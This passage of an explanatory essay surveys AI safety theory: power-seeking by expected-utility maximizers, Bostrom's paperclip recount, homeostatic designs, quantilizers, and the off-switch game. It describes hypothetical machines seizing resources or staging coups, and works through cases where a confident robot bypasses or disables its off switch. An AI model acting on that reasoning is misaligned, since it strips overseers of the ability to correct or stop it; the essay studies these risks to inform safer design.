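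In most real choices, an agent gives up one ability to gain another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions an agent could be in. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, leaving each of the others at ⅙. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two agents that value every outcome at either 1 or 0.

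| Position | Agent that likes three outcomes | Agent that likes only one |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | ⅓ |
| Favor one outcome | ⅚ | ½ |

The easily pleased agent prefers the first position, and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose when we know nothing about their goals.

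Near-absolute power is the main exception. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever it wanted, so most maximizers would have reason to seek such power unless it meant giving up too much or they already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for machines with a good chance of dominating the world, and much less so for machines that face strong rivals. How much a machine could gain by seizing power may therefore matter more than whether it maximizes exactly.

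An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, show how conflict could arise. They divide the universe into regions and consider a maximizer that doesn't care what happens in the region where people live. It still has a reason to use that region if doing so yields more resources than it consumes, as building solar panels there can. It will trade with people only while trade is more profitable than taking what they have. This argument assumes the maximizer has a use for the extra resources, which suggests giving it a goal it can finish.

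### Exactly one million paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that limiting a machine's goal may not limit its effort. He considered a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips, rather than as many as possible. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0. After the machine has made and counted the paperclips, each recount makes it more certain of the total.

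| Recounts | Chance that the total is right | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

The chance that the count is correct never reaches 100 percent, so a maximizer always prefers recounting to stopping. Better sensors and more computers would raise that chance further, and the maximizer has no reason to leave them to anyone else.

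Penalizing the machine for effort would help. If each recount reduced utility by 0.001, the machine would do one recount and stop. But the designer would have to include a penalty for every effect that matters. A machine penalized for using electricity but not for damaging other people's property would save electricity and take the property.

The designer could instead set a 95 percent threshold, as with the planner that stopped at one spare battery, and the machine could then stop after the first count. However, a plan to fill the Earth with counting machines would also meet the threshold, and the rule gives the machine no reason to avoid that plan. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a related objection. Building an expected-utility maximizer can be a very effective way to reach a threshold, so a machine with limited aims might build a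 maximizer whose aims are not limited.

### Machines that come to rest

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series of blog essays, calls for a return to cybernetics. It describes people and animals as control systems that try to reduce several errors to zero and can relax once they succeed. Since all known intelligent creatures work this way, it argues, designers should build artificial minds on the same principle. A postal AI rewarded for every package delivered would try to deliver packages without end. One that minimized delivery time might stage a coup to stop people from sending packages, but it could then become inactive.

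A reader of the essay objected that the second machine might instead take control of as much matter as possible, to make sure nobody ever sent a package again. Slime Mold Time Mold had argued that people and animals don't spend all their free time gathering power, and that people often just watch television. Their behavior is weak evidence of what a very capable machine would do, because most people and animals find it hard to gain more power.

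Whether the reader is right depends on which errors the machine acts on. Suppose nobody is sending packages, but there is a 2 percent chance that somebody will start again and cause an error of 50. A machine that responds only to its present error does nothing. A machine that minimizes predicted error starts from a prediction of 0.02 × 50 = 1, so it has a reason to take any precaution that adds less error than it prevents. The homeostatic learners described earlier also act on predictions. Prediction makes a regulator more useful, but also restores some of its reason to seek control.

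The choice of target matters too. Slime Mold Time Mold warns against having a machine control a rate of growth. A machine set to double the number of plants in a greenhouse every week, starting from 100, would need about 450 quadrillion plants after a year, even though its error was zero the whole time.

Roland Pihlakas, who helped test language models on tasks with target levels, favors giving a machine several goals, with diminishing returns on each. For a goal with a target, the penalty can be the square of the error. If a quantity is 3 units short, adding one unit reduces the penalty by 5, the next by 3 and the third by 1, while a fourth increases it by 1. For a goal without an upper limit, the score might be the square root of the amount. A machine with 100 units to divide between two such goals scores 10 by putting everything into one and about 14 by dividing the units equally. In both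 cases, the machine gains most by working on the goal that is furthest behind.

This design penalizes the machine for sacrificing everything else on its list to a single goal, but it doesn't protect anything people care about that is missing from the list. The machine is also still a maximizer, so it may act to become more certain about its targets, and with square-root scores it always gains something from more resources.

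### Choosing from what people would do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard a machine searches. Her "quantilizer" begins with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps, for example, the top 10 percent, and picks one at random according to their original probabilities.

Suppose one in 10,000 actions in the base distribution would be a disaster that the utility function doesn't penalize. If such an action has the highest score, a maximizer will choose it. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of the distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely, so its risk of disaster is at most one in 1,000. If it sampled from the top 1 percent, the limit would be one in 100. The same reasoning limits a quantilizer's expected harm, whatever the utility function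 leaves out.

Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to produce power-seeking, but they assume the base distribution gives every available outcome the same probability. A base distribution modeled on human behavior can make seizing power very unlikely.

That distribution also answers the objection about building a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely would. But handing a job to a powerful AI agent looks less bizarre now than it did in 2015. If 2 percent of human actions did this, and all of them ranked in the top tenth, the quantilizer would delegate 20 percent of the time.

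Small risks also add up. A machine that takes a one-in-1,000 risk of disaster in each of 1,000 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when actions in the base distribution tend to have extremely high or low expected utilities.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Stuart Russell kept expected utility but dropped the assumption that the machine knows exactly what to maximize. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it should start out unsure of and learn about from human behavior. He points out that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of a machine's actions, but mostly overlooked uncertainty about its objective.

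In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out what this implies for shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Being off has a utility of 0.

Suppose the action gives the person a utility of 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. If the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the action is good, acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. If the robot waits, and the person stops the action only if it is bad, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The last column shows the results if the person makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time.

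| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The robot waits because the person's decision gives it free information, and Good's rational agent looks at free evidence before choosing for the same reason. But if the robot is 95 percent confident that its action is good and the person errs 20 percent of the time, it does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler turn it off.

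Later work supports this analysis under broader assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon again find that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. They also extend the model to people who cannot compare some of the options, and so violate the completeness axiom.

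A robot becomes less useful if its designer gives it more uncertainty than the evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. But an overconfident robot is dangerous because it may be sure of the wrong thing. If the robot in the table were certain that a bad action was good, it would expect to gain by bypassing a person who sometimes errs.

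Russell's approach removes the automatic reason to resist shutdown, but only if the machine aims to satisfy human preferences and stays open to correction about them. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. If the robot had another way to learn whether the action was good, it might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide for itself.
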